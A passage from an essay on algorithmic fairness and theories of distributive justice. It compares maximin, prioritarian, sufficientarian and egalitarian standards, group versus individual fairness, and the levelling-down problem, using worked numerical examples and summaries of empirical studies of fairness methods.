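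They propose a weaker standard that some allocation always meets, and a simple procedure for finding such an allocation. At first, only the people with the lowest starting positions take turns choosing items. Each other person joins once everyone already choosing has reached that person's starting level. In the example, the poorer person takes three items, rising from 1 to 10, and the richer person then takes the fourth.

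The procedure assumes that the organisation knows everyone's starting position and can compare these positions. This assumption is more realistic for engagement with a health programme, which ARMMAN can record, than for well-being. If an organisation has to predict starting positions, it will again make errors, and anyone it wrongly judges to be well off will have to wait longer to choose.

### When the allocation rule creates the disparity

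Public agencies increasingly use algorithms to rank people for scarce services. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) examine how the ranking alone affects different groups. They compare a hierarchical rule, under which an agency serves everyone in the highest category before moving on to the next, with a weighted rule, under which each category gets a fixed share of the places. They assume that everyone within a category has the same chance of a place, so discrimination within categories and prediction error don't affect their results.

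Moon and Guha apply these rules to data from October 2024 on people in the shelters of a large North American city. Families have priority over single adults for permanent housing, and there is enough for 5 per cent of the shelter population. Under the hierarchical rule, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of non-refugees get housing. The rates differ because all the housing goes to families, and a larger share of refugees than of non-refugees are in families.

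Refugees' chance of housing is only 1.1 percentage points higher, but in relative terms it is 26 per cent higher. A weighted rule that reserves 70 per cent of the housing for families and 30 per cent for single adults reduces that relative advantage to 13 per cent. Moon and Guha think policymakers may notice the small absolute gap, while people waiting for housing experience the relative one. Relative differences can become very large when housing is scarce. If one group's chance is 40 per cent and another's is 1 per cent, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. Adding one percentage point to both roughly halves that ratio, although the absolute gap stays the same.

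Changing a loss function would not affect these results. They show that an allocation rule can produce disparities without a model contributing to them, but not how often the rule is the main cause in practice. The disparity is also not necessarily unjust. A prioritarian who thought families in shelters were worse off than single adults could accept it, although they would also want to know whether family status measures need well enough.

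### What better predictions are worth

If justice requires helping the worst-off, an agency has to find them, but predicting who they are costs money that the agency could spend on help. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* compares individual targeting, which predicts each person's welfare, with unit targeting, which helps everyone in the worst-off neighbourhoods or other units.

Suppose that helping one person costs one unit of money and predicting everyone's welfare costs 100. With a budget of 300, individual targeting helps 200 people, and if 80 per cent of them are in need, that is 160 needy people. Unit targeting helps all 300 people in the three poorest neighbourhoods, and if 70 per cent of them are in need, that is 210. With a budget of 600, individual targeting helps 500 people, of whom 400 are in need at the same 80 per cent rate. Unit targeting has to extend to three less poor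 neighbourhoods, and if half of the people there are in need, it helps 360 needy people in total.

The paper finds that unit targeting is more efficient when the budget is small, data are expensive, people are badly off on average, inequality is high and an individual's welfare is hard to predict. It builds on a model by Shirali and colleagues, who found that individual targeting does better only when the budget is high and inequality between units is low. High inequality between neighbourhoods favours unit targeting because a person's address is then already a good predictor of their welfare.

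These results come from a utilitarian model, which adds up gains in welfare and assumes that help is worth the same to everyone until their welfare reaches a maximum. In that model, helping someone at 0.1 is worth no more than helping someone at 0.6, provided neither reaches the maximum. A prioritarian would value helping the first person more, and so might be willing to pay more for predictions that distinguish the very worst off from the moderately poor.

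An agency can also know who is badly off without knowing whom a programme would help most. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this gap between prediction and intervention among the recurring shortcomings of systems that base decisions about people on predictions. Suppose an agency has two places for three job seekers, whose chances of finding work are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A place would raise these chances by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Giving the places to the two people with the lowest chances leaves the three with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Giving them to the two who would gain most leaves 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, which is a higher total but much less equal. (The proportions match an example in *From fair predictions to just decisions*.) An agency that predicts only who will stay unemployed can follow the first rule but not the second.

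### Whether to change the loss or the rule

An agency can test whether prediction is the problem by keeping its allocation rule fixed and replacing past predictions with the actual outcomes. In the cancer example, perfect foresight would let the hospital treat exactly the patients who would have no side effects. The minority's average would rise from −0.352 to −0.232 and the majority's from −0.288 to −0.168. Better predictions would help both groups, but the gap between them would stay at 0.064. To close it without harming anyone, the hospital would need a treatment that worked better for the minority. According to Baumann and colleagues, the minority suffers more side effects because the subjects in clinical trials were not representative.

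If better predictions would help, the next step is to find out why the current ones are bad. A designer can add data or features for the badly served group and see whether its losses fall. If they fall substantially, the unequal performance was avoidable, and Lazar and Stone would say the designer should have avoided it. If they barely change, reweighting the loss may only move errors to other people. It is also important to follow people up after the decision, since only data on their health, income or employment can show whether lower losses go with better lives.

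The opposite test keeps the predictions fixed and changes the allocation rule or the number of places. If either change affects the position of the worst-off much more than perfect predictions would, the agency should work on the rule or the budget. Moon and Guha's shelter example is such a case, since it has no prediction errors to correct.

A third option is to change how much an error harms the person who suffers it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that marginalised groups currently bear the burden of poor classification, because models disproportionately misjudge their members as high-risk. It suggests using liability to shift that burden to the companies that provide the models, or sometimes to the people who make the decisions. This would also give companies a reason to improve the models. But money cannot fully make up for time in jail, so liability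 works better as an incentive than as a remedy in such cases.

None of this evidence would fully settle the disagreement about predictive justice. If Lazar and Stone are right, a model that performs avoidably worse for a disadvantaged group is open to criticism even if nobody ends up worse off. But since they also think outcomes matter more, evidence about outcomes should usually determine what to fix first.

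Agencies often lack that evidence. An agency that always gives programme places to the people it ranks highest never learns how they would have done without one, or how lower-ranked people would have done with one. A lottery among candidates near the cut-off would provide some of this information. It would also be a fair way to choose between people whose claims the agency cannot tell apart.

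## Whether justice is owed to individuals or to groups

The comparison of the four models has so far treated each group as one person. If a group's benefit is instead the share of its members for whom the model is right, each model leaves some individuals with a benefit of 0, so maximin ranks the four models equally when applied to individuals. Leximin would select Model 1, the utilitarian choice, because that model leaves the fewest people at 0. Both rules select Model 3 when applied to group averages.

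Most theories of distributive justice compare individuals, while most fairness metrics compare group averages. Anyone using the metrics to apply the theories has to explain how the two are related.

### Departures from an ideal distribution

Hertweck and colleagues argue that group metrics do not test whether a system satisfies a principle of justice. In their account, the principle describes an ideal distribution among individuals. No real system achieves it, so some people get less than they should. Group metrics test whether these departures fall unfairly on some groups, which Hertweck and colleagues call structural injustice. (They use the term narrowly, for patterns that show up in data about a system's decisions.)

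A designer therefore has to measure both how far the whole distribution is from the ideal and how the departures are spread across groups. In one of their examples, all the students in a class deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group. Suppose the larger group has 95 students and the smaller one has five. If a B counts as 3 and a C as 2, the variance of the grades is only about 0.05, so the distribution is nearly equal. The variance would be the same if the five Cs had gone to students from both groups, so only a comparison between groups can reveal the bias.

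Groups can also get similar results when similar individuals do not. If a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin, some applicants who would repay are approved and others are refused, but with enough applicants the approval rates will be similar in every group.

When different models score best on the two measurements, the designer has to decide which measurement matters more. One option Hertweck and colleagues suggest is to make the group test a constraint and then choose the model that best fulfils the principle. They compare this to Rawls's ranking of fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle.

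### Principles that need alternatives

Hertweck and colleagues point out that one can check whether a single distribution meets the sufficientarian standard, but checking maximin requires comparing it with the alternatives. Prioritarianism also requires this comparison, while egalitarianism does not. An auditor who knew only about Model 2 could report that its gap is 0.29 and that C is below a threshold of 0.8, but would have to know about Model 3 to say whether Model 2 satisfies maximin.

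This makes departures from the ideal harder to define for some principles than for others. A sufficientarian can see who is below the threshold. Under maximin, how much anyone ought to get depends on which models count as feasible. If only the four models are feasible, Model 2 gives C 0.04 less than maximin would. If better data would allow a model that gave every group 0.75, C's shortfall would be 0.19. A company could therefore make its model look closer to maximin by considering fewer alternatives.

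Egalitarians also need a reference point, since people can be equal at any level. Hertweck and colleagues suggest using the distribution in which everyone gets the current average. Under Model 2, A is 0.13 above that average, B is 0.03 above it and C is 0.16 below it.

One proposal for maximin is to measure the expected benefit of the worst-off 5 per cent of people, since the single worst-off person may be an outlier. This measure is conditional value at risk, applied to benefits instead of losses. The test of fairness between groups could then be whether members of every group are equally likely to be among that 5 per cent, or whether the worst-off 5 per cent of each group do equally well.

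### The same wages for different people

Hertweck and colleagues use a wage example to show why maximin needs a group test. In the example, people whose names begin with B belong to a marginalised group.

| Hourly wage | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | Anna | Berta | Anton | Basti | Adriana | Barbara |
| Second distribution | Berta | Basti | Barbara | Anna | Anton | Adriana |

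Maximin ranks the two distributions equally because the lowest wage is €10 in both. Leximin does too, because the six wages are the same, and so does any other rule that ignores who gets what, including the utilitarian sum and every prioritarian sum. But in the first distribution group A averages €30 and group B €40, while in the second the three lowest wages all go to group B, which averages €20 compared with €50 for group A.

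Hertweck and colleagues think that someone who accepts maximin and cares about structural injustice should prefer the first distribution. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that the groups have similar talents and motivation, and that the inequality results from unequal opportunities. If an employer assigned the six wages at random, group B would get the three lowest one time in 20, and it is hard to see what complaint the group would then have. If opportunities are unequal, a principle of equal opportunity gives a good reason to prefer the first distribution, but maximin does not.

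A simpler approach is to apply maximin directly to group averages, as minimax group training does, but this can overlook the people who are worst off. Suppose 95 members of one group have a benefit of 0.9 and five have 0.1, while everyone in another group has 0.6. The averages are 0.86 and 0.60, so maximin prioritizes the second group and gives no priority to the five people at 0.1.

Rigobon describes group minimax as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, and argues that individual minimax is closer to the veil of ignorance. People who know how each group fares, and are unsure only which group they belong to, face less uncertainty than Rawls intended. However, Hertweck and colleagues point out that Rawls illustrated the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes. Comparing group averages is therefore reasonably faithful to Rawls if the groups are social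 classes, but not if they are simply the categories in a dataset.

### Whether sufficientarians should want equal shortfalls

For a sufficientarian system, Hertweck and colleagues propose testing whether the share of people above the threshold t is the same in every group:

P(U > t | group a) = P(U > t | group b)

The test is egalitarian, although the sufficientarian principle is not. It is meant to catch cases such as one where 95 per cent of people have enough and the other 5 per cent all belong to the same group. It must be used alongside a measure of the overall share of people who have enough, because a system that gave only 1 per cent of each group enough would pass.

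A sufficientarian has a reason to reject the test. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. One model gives enough to 95 people in the first group and 90 in the second, and another gives enough to 85 people in each group. Only the second model passes, but it leaves 30 people below the threshold instead of 15.

The test also has some merit. The negative thesis applies only once everyone has enough, so it leaves open how to treat people when some must fall short. If a model can bring only 180 of 200 people up to the threshold, all 200 have a claim to be among the 180, and a sufficientarian can object if the 20 who miss out are all from one group.

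The most plausible position for a sufficientarian is to use the test as a tiebreaker between models that give equally many people enough, and as a warning that some of the shortfall may be avoidable. Making the test a constraint would give equality a priority that sufficientarians reject. Hertweck and colleagues recognise that people can reasonably disagree about this, and they offer the minimum share for each group, mentioned earlier, as an alternative.

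### Inequality within and between groups

The generalised entropy index makes it possible to calculate how much inequality a comparison of averages leaves out. For groups that do not overlap, the index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone had their group's average benefit. With α = 2, the within-group part is

Σ (n_g/n) · (μ_g/μ)² · GE_g

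where n_g/n is the group's share of the population, μ_g is its average benefit, μ is the overall average and GE_g is the index calculated for that group alone.

For the four models in the table, if each person's benefit is 1 when the model is right about them and 0 when it is wrong, a group's benefit is the share of its members for whom the model is right. The index then splits as follows.

| | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
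|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.167 |
| Model 2 | 0.014 | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| Model 3 | 0.002 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

From Model 1 to Model 4, inequality between groups disappears while total inequality triples. With all-or-nothing benefits, the total rises only because accuracy falls. When benefits vary by degree, the total can rise even if the average benefit stays the same. Suppose two people in one group have benefits of 6 each and two in another have 4 each. The index is 0.02, all of it between groups. If the benefits change to 9 and 1 in the first group and 5 and 5 in the second, the groups' averages become equal, but the index rises to 0.16.

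Speicher and colleagues compare two models from the same set of sufficiently accurate candidates, one with the lowest total inequality and one with the lowest between-group inequality. They prove that whenever the second has less between-group inequality than the first, it must have more within-group inequality and more total inequality. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a model that does not minimise total inequality has a higher total than one that does. The proof does not establish how large the increase is in practice.

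As classifiers trained on COMPAS were held to tighter limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality rose over part of the range. When the decision threshold of an ordinary classifier was varied, the total inequality index reached nearly 0.6, but the part due to differences between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01.

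When benefits are all-or-nothing, the between-group part of inequality is small even if the difference between the groups is serious. If a model is right about 70 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another group of the same size, the gap accounts for only about 1 per cent of total inequality. Most of the rest is inequality within each group, between people the model got right and people it got wrong.

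Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, train classifiers to minimise error while keeping the total index below a limit. Because the limit applies to the sum of inequality within and between groups, it restricts both, but it may do little to narrow a gap between groups. Another problem is the weight that the index gives to inequality within each group, which depends on α. With α = 2, inequality within group A counts about 5.6 times as much as the same inequality within group C under Model 1, because A's average benefit is higher. With α = 0, each group's weight is its share of the population, but the index is infinite if anyone has a benefit of 0. Jin and colleagues avoid this by giving every outcome a positive value.

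### Expected and realised benefit

Much of the inequality within groups comes from chance, and principles of justice differ in how they treat this inequality. Suppose an agency has one place on a programme and tosses a coin to choose between two people with equal claims. Each has an expected benefit of 0.5, but one ends up with 1 and the other with 0.

A utilitarian can ignore the distinction because, as *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes, the sum of people's expected benefits always equals the expected sum of their benefits. Maximin can give different results depending on whether expectations are taken before or after identifying the worst-off person. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) contrasts minimising the highest expected cost, max E[cᵢ], with minimising the expected highest cost, E[max cᵢ]. If missing out on the place has a cost of 1, the coin toss scores 0.5 on the first measure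 and 1 on the second.

Prioritarians also have to choose between assessing expected benefits and assessing the benefits people actually receive. Suppose the agency could instead give both people a benefit of 0.3 for certain. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of expected benefits scores the coin toss at 1.41 and the certain benefits at 1.10, and so prefers the toss. One who sums the square roots of actual benefits scores the toss at 1 whichever way it lands, and so prefers the certain benefits.

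The same choice arises for whole models. A mirror image of Model 1 would give A 0.40, B 0.90 and C 0.95. If the designer tossed a coin to choose between this model and Model 1, A and C would each have an expected benefit of 0.675, so maximin applied to expected benefits would rank the toss above Model 3. But one group would get 0.40 whichever model was chosen. Tossing a separate coin for each person would bring the average benefits of A and C close to 0.675, although individuals would still fare unequally.

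Equal prospects have some moral value. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, compares two societies in which a few people are much better off than the rest. In one, the better-off are a hereditary aristocracy, while in the other, everyone has an equal chance at birth of joining them. Temkin thinks the second society is better, but still objectionable, because many people are worse off through no choice of their own.

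Lotteries seem most acceptable when a good cannot be divided and nobody knows who should have it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting people's claims. If more people deserve a good than can receive it, a lottery gives each claim some weight. The paper adds that strict rankings exaggerate how certain predictions are. A ranking always favours an applicant who scores 0.61 over one who scores 0.60, even if the model's typical error is ten times the difference. A lottery weighted by score would give them chances of 50.4 and 49.6 per cent.

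Medicine follows a similar rule. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), randomised trials treat patients equally before random assignment and unequally after it, and medical ethics permits them only when nobody yet knows which treatment is better. That supports a lottery between the two applicants, but not a coin toss for every loan when the bank has good evidence about who can repay.

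A floor on a group's average benefit does not guarantee any particular member a good result, or even a good chance of one. Suppose a model meets a floor of 0.6 by being right about 60 of a group's 100 members. If nothing could have distinguished the other 40 in advance, each member arguably had a 0.6 chance of a correct prediction. But if the 40 are the group's rural members, and the model is always wrong about such people, their chance was 0.

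### The case for comparing groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008) describes a similar debate about whether to measure health inequalities between individuals or between social groups. Hardly anyone in that debate thinks groups matter apart from their members. Iris Marion Young, for example, agrees that individuals are the basic unit of moral concern. But she argues that the most troubling inequalities come from social structures, such as class, race and gender, which shape people's prospects through their positions in society. One can identify these inequalities only by comparing groups.

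Another reason to compare groups, given by Daniel Hausman, is that inequalities between social groups are usually better evidence of differences in well-being than inequalities between individuals. A person who is less healthy than another may not be worse off overall, because they may have more friends or greater accomplishments. This argument applies well to predictive models. One refused loan is weak evidence of how someone's life is going, but if banks refuse members of a poor group more often, advantages elsewhere are unlikely to make up for it. Hausman allows an exception for inequalities too large for anything to compensate for, which would probably include wrongful imprisonment.

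Individual fairness is also hard to check in practice, because a designer would need to know how similar two people are, or each person's true chance of repaying a loan. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, explains that neither is usually available. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a group a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and half of them repay. Perhaps everyone's chance really was 50 per cent, or perhaps half were certain to repay and half were certain to default. The repayment records are the same either way, so the bank can use them to check the group's average but not any one person's chance.

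### The case for comparing individuals

Temkin argues that groups are not proper objects of moral concern, even if there are practical reasons to focus on them. If white people are better off on average than black people, an egalitarian should favour transfers from better-off white people to worse-off black people. But transfers from worse-off white people to better-off black people would normally make inequality worse, even though they would narrow the gap between the averages. Similarly, a lending model that equalised approval rates by approving more loans to the richest members of a poor group would satisfy statistical parity without helping anyone who was badly off.

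The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises two further problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, there seems to be no reason why inequality between groups should be more unjust than equally large inequality within them. Second, a population can be divided into groups in many ways, each of which gives a different answer. One reply is to choose the groups that reflect the main social causes of inequality. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the unjust inequalities may not lie between these groups, and that some inequalities with natural causes are also unjust.

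The choice of groups can hide unfairness. Suppose equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men apply for a job, and the employer interviews all the black men and white women but nobody else. The interview rate is 50 per cent for men, women, black people and white people, so testing race and sex separately shows no disparity. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. Testing combinations of characteristics would reveal it here, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations, and most datasets contain too few people to test them all.

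Nir Eyal's view seems the best way to reconcile the two cases. Eyal holds that gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged groups are not unfair in themselves, but are often "rough indicators" of discrimination or other injustices. *Social groups and normative individualism* likewise treats groups as necessary for analysing injustice, but denies that they suffer any injustice beyond what their members suffer. If that is right, a designer who finds a gap should find out which individuals are worse off and why, because closing the gap may not help them.

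Binns applies a similar idea to a dispute in hiring. An employer adjusts a model that favours men, and a man who is then not invited to interview complains that women with very similar qualifications were. Binns attributes such apparent conflicts between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups to unstated assumptions about where the unfairness comes from. Suppose the model rates women five points too low because it was trained on biased records. A woman who scores 75 is then as qualified as a man who scores 80, and the adjustment treats similar people alike. If the original scores were accurate, the man would have a much stronger complaint.

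Binns also points out that a model's predictions are never purely individual, because people with the same recorded features get the same prediction. A bank that knows ten yes-or-no facts about its applicants can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of person. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly among them, there would be about ten of each kind. If three of those ten defaulted, the true default rate for people like them could easily be 15 or 45 per cent. Dividing people into smaller groups brings a fairness test closer to individuals but makes it less reliable.

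## Whether equality may be achieved by making people worse off

In the table of four models, a strict parity constraint permits only Model 4, although Models 2 and 3 are better for all three groups. Many philosophers see such choices, which make everyone worse off for the sake of equality, as a strong reason not to value equality for its own sake.

### The levelling-down objection

Parfit named this the levelling down objection. Suppose a misfortune makes the better off as badly off as everybody else. Telic egalitarians, who think inequality makes an outcome worse in itself, have to say that the misfortune was good in one way, although it harmed some people and helped nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat a harsher case from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one of them goes overboard. If nobody does, all three die and the outcome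 is perfectly equal.

The usual reply is Temkin's pluralism. An egalitarian who also values well-being can say that Model 4 is better than Model 2 in one respect and much worse overall. With a gap penalty, keeping λ within the limit described earlier ensures that any model that is worse for every group gets a worse score.

Temkin also attacks the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Many people would think it bad if sinners fared better than saints, even if changing this would benefit no one. The objection is therefore not decisive, though the example leaves open whether equality is one of the things that can be good without being good for anyone.

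Prioritarians deny that Model 4 is better in any respect. But their scores also equal average benefit minus a deduction for inequality, which is zero under Model 4. The philosopher Campbell Brown therefore asks critics of egalitarianism to explain what "better in a respect" means. Prioritarians can answer that the deduction only rearranges the sum, and that their reasons concern how badly off each person is.

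Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they oppose unequal treatment and need not see anything good in an equal outcome. But a strict parity constraint forbids inequality whatever its source. A training algorithm under that constraint would select Model 4 over Model 2, though few egalitarians of any kind would make that choice.

### Harm to one group and harm to all

Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" broadly, to include cases where one group loses while another gains, if the loss was not necessary for the gain. Parfit's objection applies only when nobody gains, and the clearest case is one where everybody loses. The table shows how each group's benefit changes when a designer replaces one model with another.

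| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 to Model 2 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| Model 1 to Model 4 | −0.45 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Model 2 to Model 4 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

C does better under Model 4 than under Model 1. A designer who started with ordinary training and then imposed parity would therefore see the worst-off group improve. They might never discover that Model 2 would have helped C more while harming A and B much less.

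### How training levels down

A parity constraint requires groups to match on some rate but does not set the level. A bank satisfies statistical parity if it approves 0, 40 or 100 per cent of both men and women. The level depends on the rest of the objective, which is usually accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these.

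Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. It approves 50 men, including ten with a chance of 0.55 and ten with a chance of 0.65. It approves only 30 women, and the women next most likely to repay are ten with a chance of 0.45 and ten with a chance of 0.35. Refusing a man at 0.55 or approving a woman at 0.45 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1. Refusing a man at 0.65 or approving a woman at 0.35 lowers it by 0.3.

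| Way to reach parity | Men approved | Women approved | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the men's rate | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Change both rates | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Raise the women's rate | 50 | 50 | 4 |

Maximising accuracy therefore leads to a rate of 40 per cent, and ten men lose their loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues credit Corbett-Davies and colleagues with proving in 2017 that this strategy is optimal when a model's scores are accurate probabilities. They add that other fairness methods do much the same implicitly.

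The most accurate way to reach parity also depends on the size of each group. If there were only ten men, with the same proportions at each level, lowering their rate to 30 per cent would mean 0.4 fewer correct decisions, while raising the women's rate by ten points would mean 1 fewer. The most accurate way to reach parity would then be to refuse two more men and approve no more women, which is levelling down in Parfit's sense. With 100 men and ten women, the most accurate way would be to raise the women's rate to 50 per cent. Other things being equal, parity is therefore more likely to help a disadvantaged group if that group is a small minority.

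### The early evidence

In 2023, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult data about incomes and imposed three constraints in turn: equal rates of favourable predictions, equal true negative rates and equal true positive rates. They let the trees grow to ten levels instead of four, so that the models could treat men and women differently. Each constraint raised the rate for the group with the lower one and reduced it for the other group. A code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360, which reweights the training examples, produced the same pattern. (The paper's text says that this test used German credit data, but a caption names the Adult data.)

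The disadvantaged group gained in both tests, so neither test shows harm to every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the other group's losses were unnecessary. Their objection is plausible where each group can have its own threshold and favourable decisions are not scarce. The bank in the example can approve ten more women without refusing ten men, unless it can give only a fixed number of loans.

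In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. They then applied existing methods for making performance more equal between men and women. Averaged over 13 attributes, every one of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups compared with ordinary training, and all but one lowered the true positive rate.

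They explain this by splitting the gap between two groups' error rates into three sources:

|(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

N is the error from inconsistent labels, B is the error from the model failing to fit the data, and V is the additional error from generalising to new cases. Each image usually has only one label, and a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so N and B are close to zero. Nearly all of the gap on new images then comes from V, and constraints on the training images do little to reduce it.

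The methods still narrowed the gap on new images. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier that guesses at random has equal true positive rates across groups, so a method can reduce the gap by making the network worse.

The gap between groups can also widen while accuracy improves for the worse-served group. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic images to a training set of 10,000 photographs, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent for the worse-served sex and from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent overall, while the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. These gains in accuracy are tiny, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have called the more accurate network less fair.

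Hu and Chen study the question mathematically, again treating a favourable prediction as the benefit. They analyse support vector machines, which separate people into two classes with a flat boundary. As a convenient stand-in for a parity constraint, they limit the covariance between group membership and people's distance from the boundary. Tightening this limit moves the boundary and worsens the training objective, often without changing any predictions. At some points, however, a person loses a favourable prediction and nobody gains one.

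Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" model can mean choosing one that is worse for both groups and for the designer. On the Adult data, the shares of men and women with favourable predictions rose and fell irregularly as the constraint tightened. This refutes the idea that a stricter constraint always helps somebody, but it is weak evidence about how often people lose or how much. The use of covariance as a stand-in for the gap between the two shares also matters, because lowering the covariance does not guarantee a smaller gap.

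### Newer tests

Zietlow and colleagues' finding does not seem to hold for the records that banks and courts typically use. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks, such as predicting credit risk or reoffending, with two groups in each task, and ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times. The table shows how often each rate changed significantly.

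| | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions, privileged group | 7.4% | 52.0% |
| Favourable predictions, unprivileged group | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 7.4% | 50.8% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 55.5% | 4.3% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern. The unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions fell in only eight combinations, so both groups' rates fell together in at most eight. The paper does not count gains and losses jointly, so the number of combinations in which the privileged group's rate fell and the unprivileged group's did not rise could be anywhere from none to 92.

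The term "zero-sum" also obscures large differences between methods. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot infer group membership, lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the other group's by 0.6. FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data, lowered the privileged group's rate by the same amount but raised the other group's by 4.9.

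Chen and colleagues then applied the strongest method, MirrorFair, to the unprivileged group alone. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher rate of favourable predictions in 19 of the 32 tasks. The unprivileged group's rate did not change significantly in 31 tasks, and overall accuracy did not change significantly in 28. The gap between the groups' rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, so the version that lowered the privileged group's rate more would usually score better on a parity metric. The selective version gives a favourable prediction to about one more person in every hundred, so it cannot be used if the number of places is fixed. The law may also forbid applying different rules to the two groups.

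Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found much larger losses on US census data. One method Tomar tested sets thresholds for each group to equalise both true positive and false positive rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive and true negative rates, fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination. If one group's outcomes are hard to predict, no threshold gives that group both a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. Equalising the rates then requires worsening predictions for the other groups until all groups have a combination of rates that every group can reach.

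Tomar concludes that every group's performance falls by a similar amount. The evidence is only suggestive, because the worst-served group was often different after the method was applied, and the comparison of individual groups was noisy. Only 1.7 per cent of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex kept overall accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar method and found that it raised the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions in 22 of 32 tasks. The two results are compatible because they concern different benefits. Suppose that 40 of a group's 100 members would repay a loan. A bank first approves 30 of these 40 and ten who would default, so it makes 80 correct decisions. After a change, it approves 34 who would repay and 20 who would default, so it makes 74. The group receives 14 more loans but six fewer correct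 decisions, so whether it has gained or lost depends on which of the two counts as the benefit.

Under a legal settlement, Meta has to reduce demographic differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as housing and jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that a company can meet the settlement's metrics by showing the ads to fewer people. In tests with real ads, Meta's system did reduce the differences, but it also raised advertisers' costs and so reduced exposure to the ads. Baumann found the same risk in simulations, along with a simple remedy, which is to keep the total number of views fixed so that if fewer men see an ad, more women have to see it.

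Greater equality does not always reduce predictive performance. *FairSelect* (2026) tested fairness methods singly and in combination. Only a minority of the single-method runs improved fairness, but some combinations improved it substantially while maintaining or raising predictive performance. A drop in performance in one test may therefore be due to the method rather than to equality itself.

### Pareto-optimal for whom

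A model is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better by one measure without being worse by another. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such models. Whether choosing from the frontier prevents levelling down depends on the measures.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the frontier between the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. It proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, every rule on this frontier sets a threshold for each group on people's probability of success. Some of these rules select the people below their group's threshold, who are the least likely in the group to succeed.

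Suppose the decision-maker's utility is the average benefit shown in the table of four models, and the fairness score is the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. All four models are then Pareto-optimal. Model 4 is Pareto-optimal because it alone has a gap of zero, even though Models 2 and 3 are better for every group. If the fairness score is instead the lowest group's benefit, which Wilms and Heitz's framework also allows, Models 2 and 3 do better than Model 4 on both utility and fairness. A designer who wants to rule out levelling down has to compare the benefits each group receives.

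### Positional goods

One defence of levelling down is that some goods are positional, meaning that their value to a person depends on how much others have. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that taking such a good from people who have more of it can make those who have less better off in absolute terms.

Suppose that groups A, B and C compete for the same jobs, and that the benefits in the table are the shares of suitable vacancies that a model alerts each group to. Suppose also that a group's chance of getting a job depends only on its share of all the alerts. C's share is 18 per cent under Model 1, 26 per cent under Model 2, 31 per cent under Model 3 and 33 per cent under Model 4. Model 4 is then the best model for C, because it transfers jobs from A and B to C.

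Few benefits are purely positional, though. Alerts also help people find work that suits them. If C's benefit is a weighted average of its own level and its share, Model 4 is better for C than Model 3 only if the share has a weight above about 83 per cent. The defence fails completely for a cancer diagnosis, which is just as valuable to one patient when another also gets one. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified in competition for jobs or education, but think it typically inappropriate for accuracy in cancer screening.

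### Disrespect and pressure

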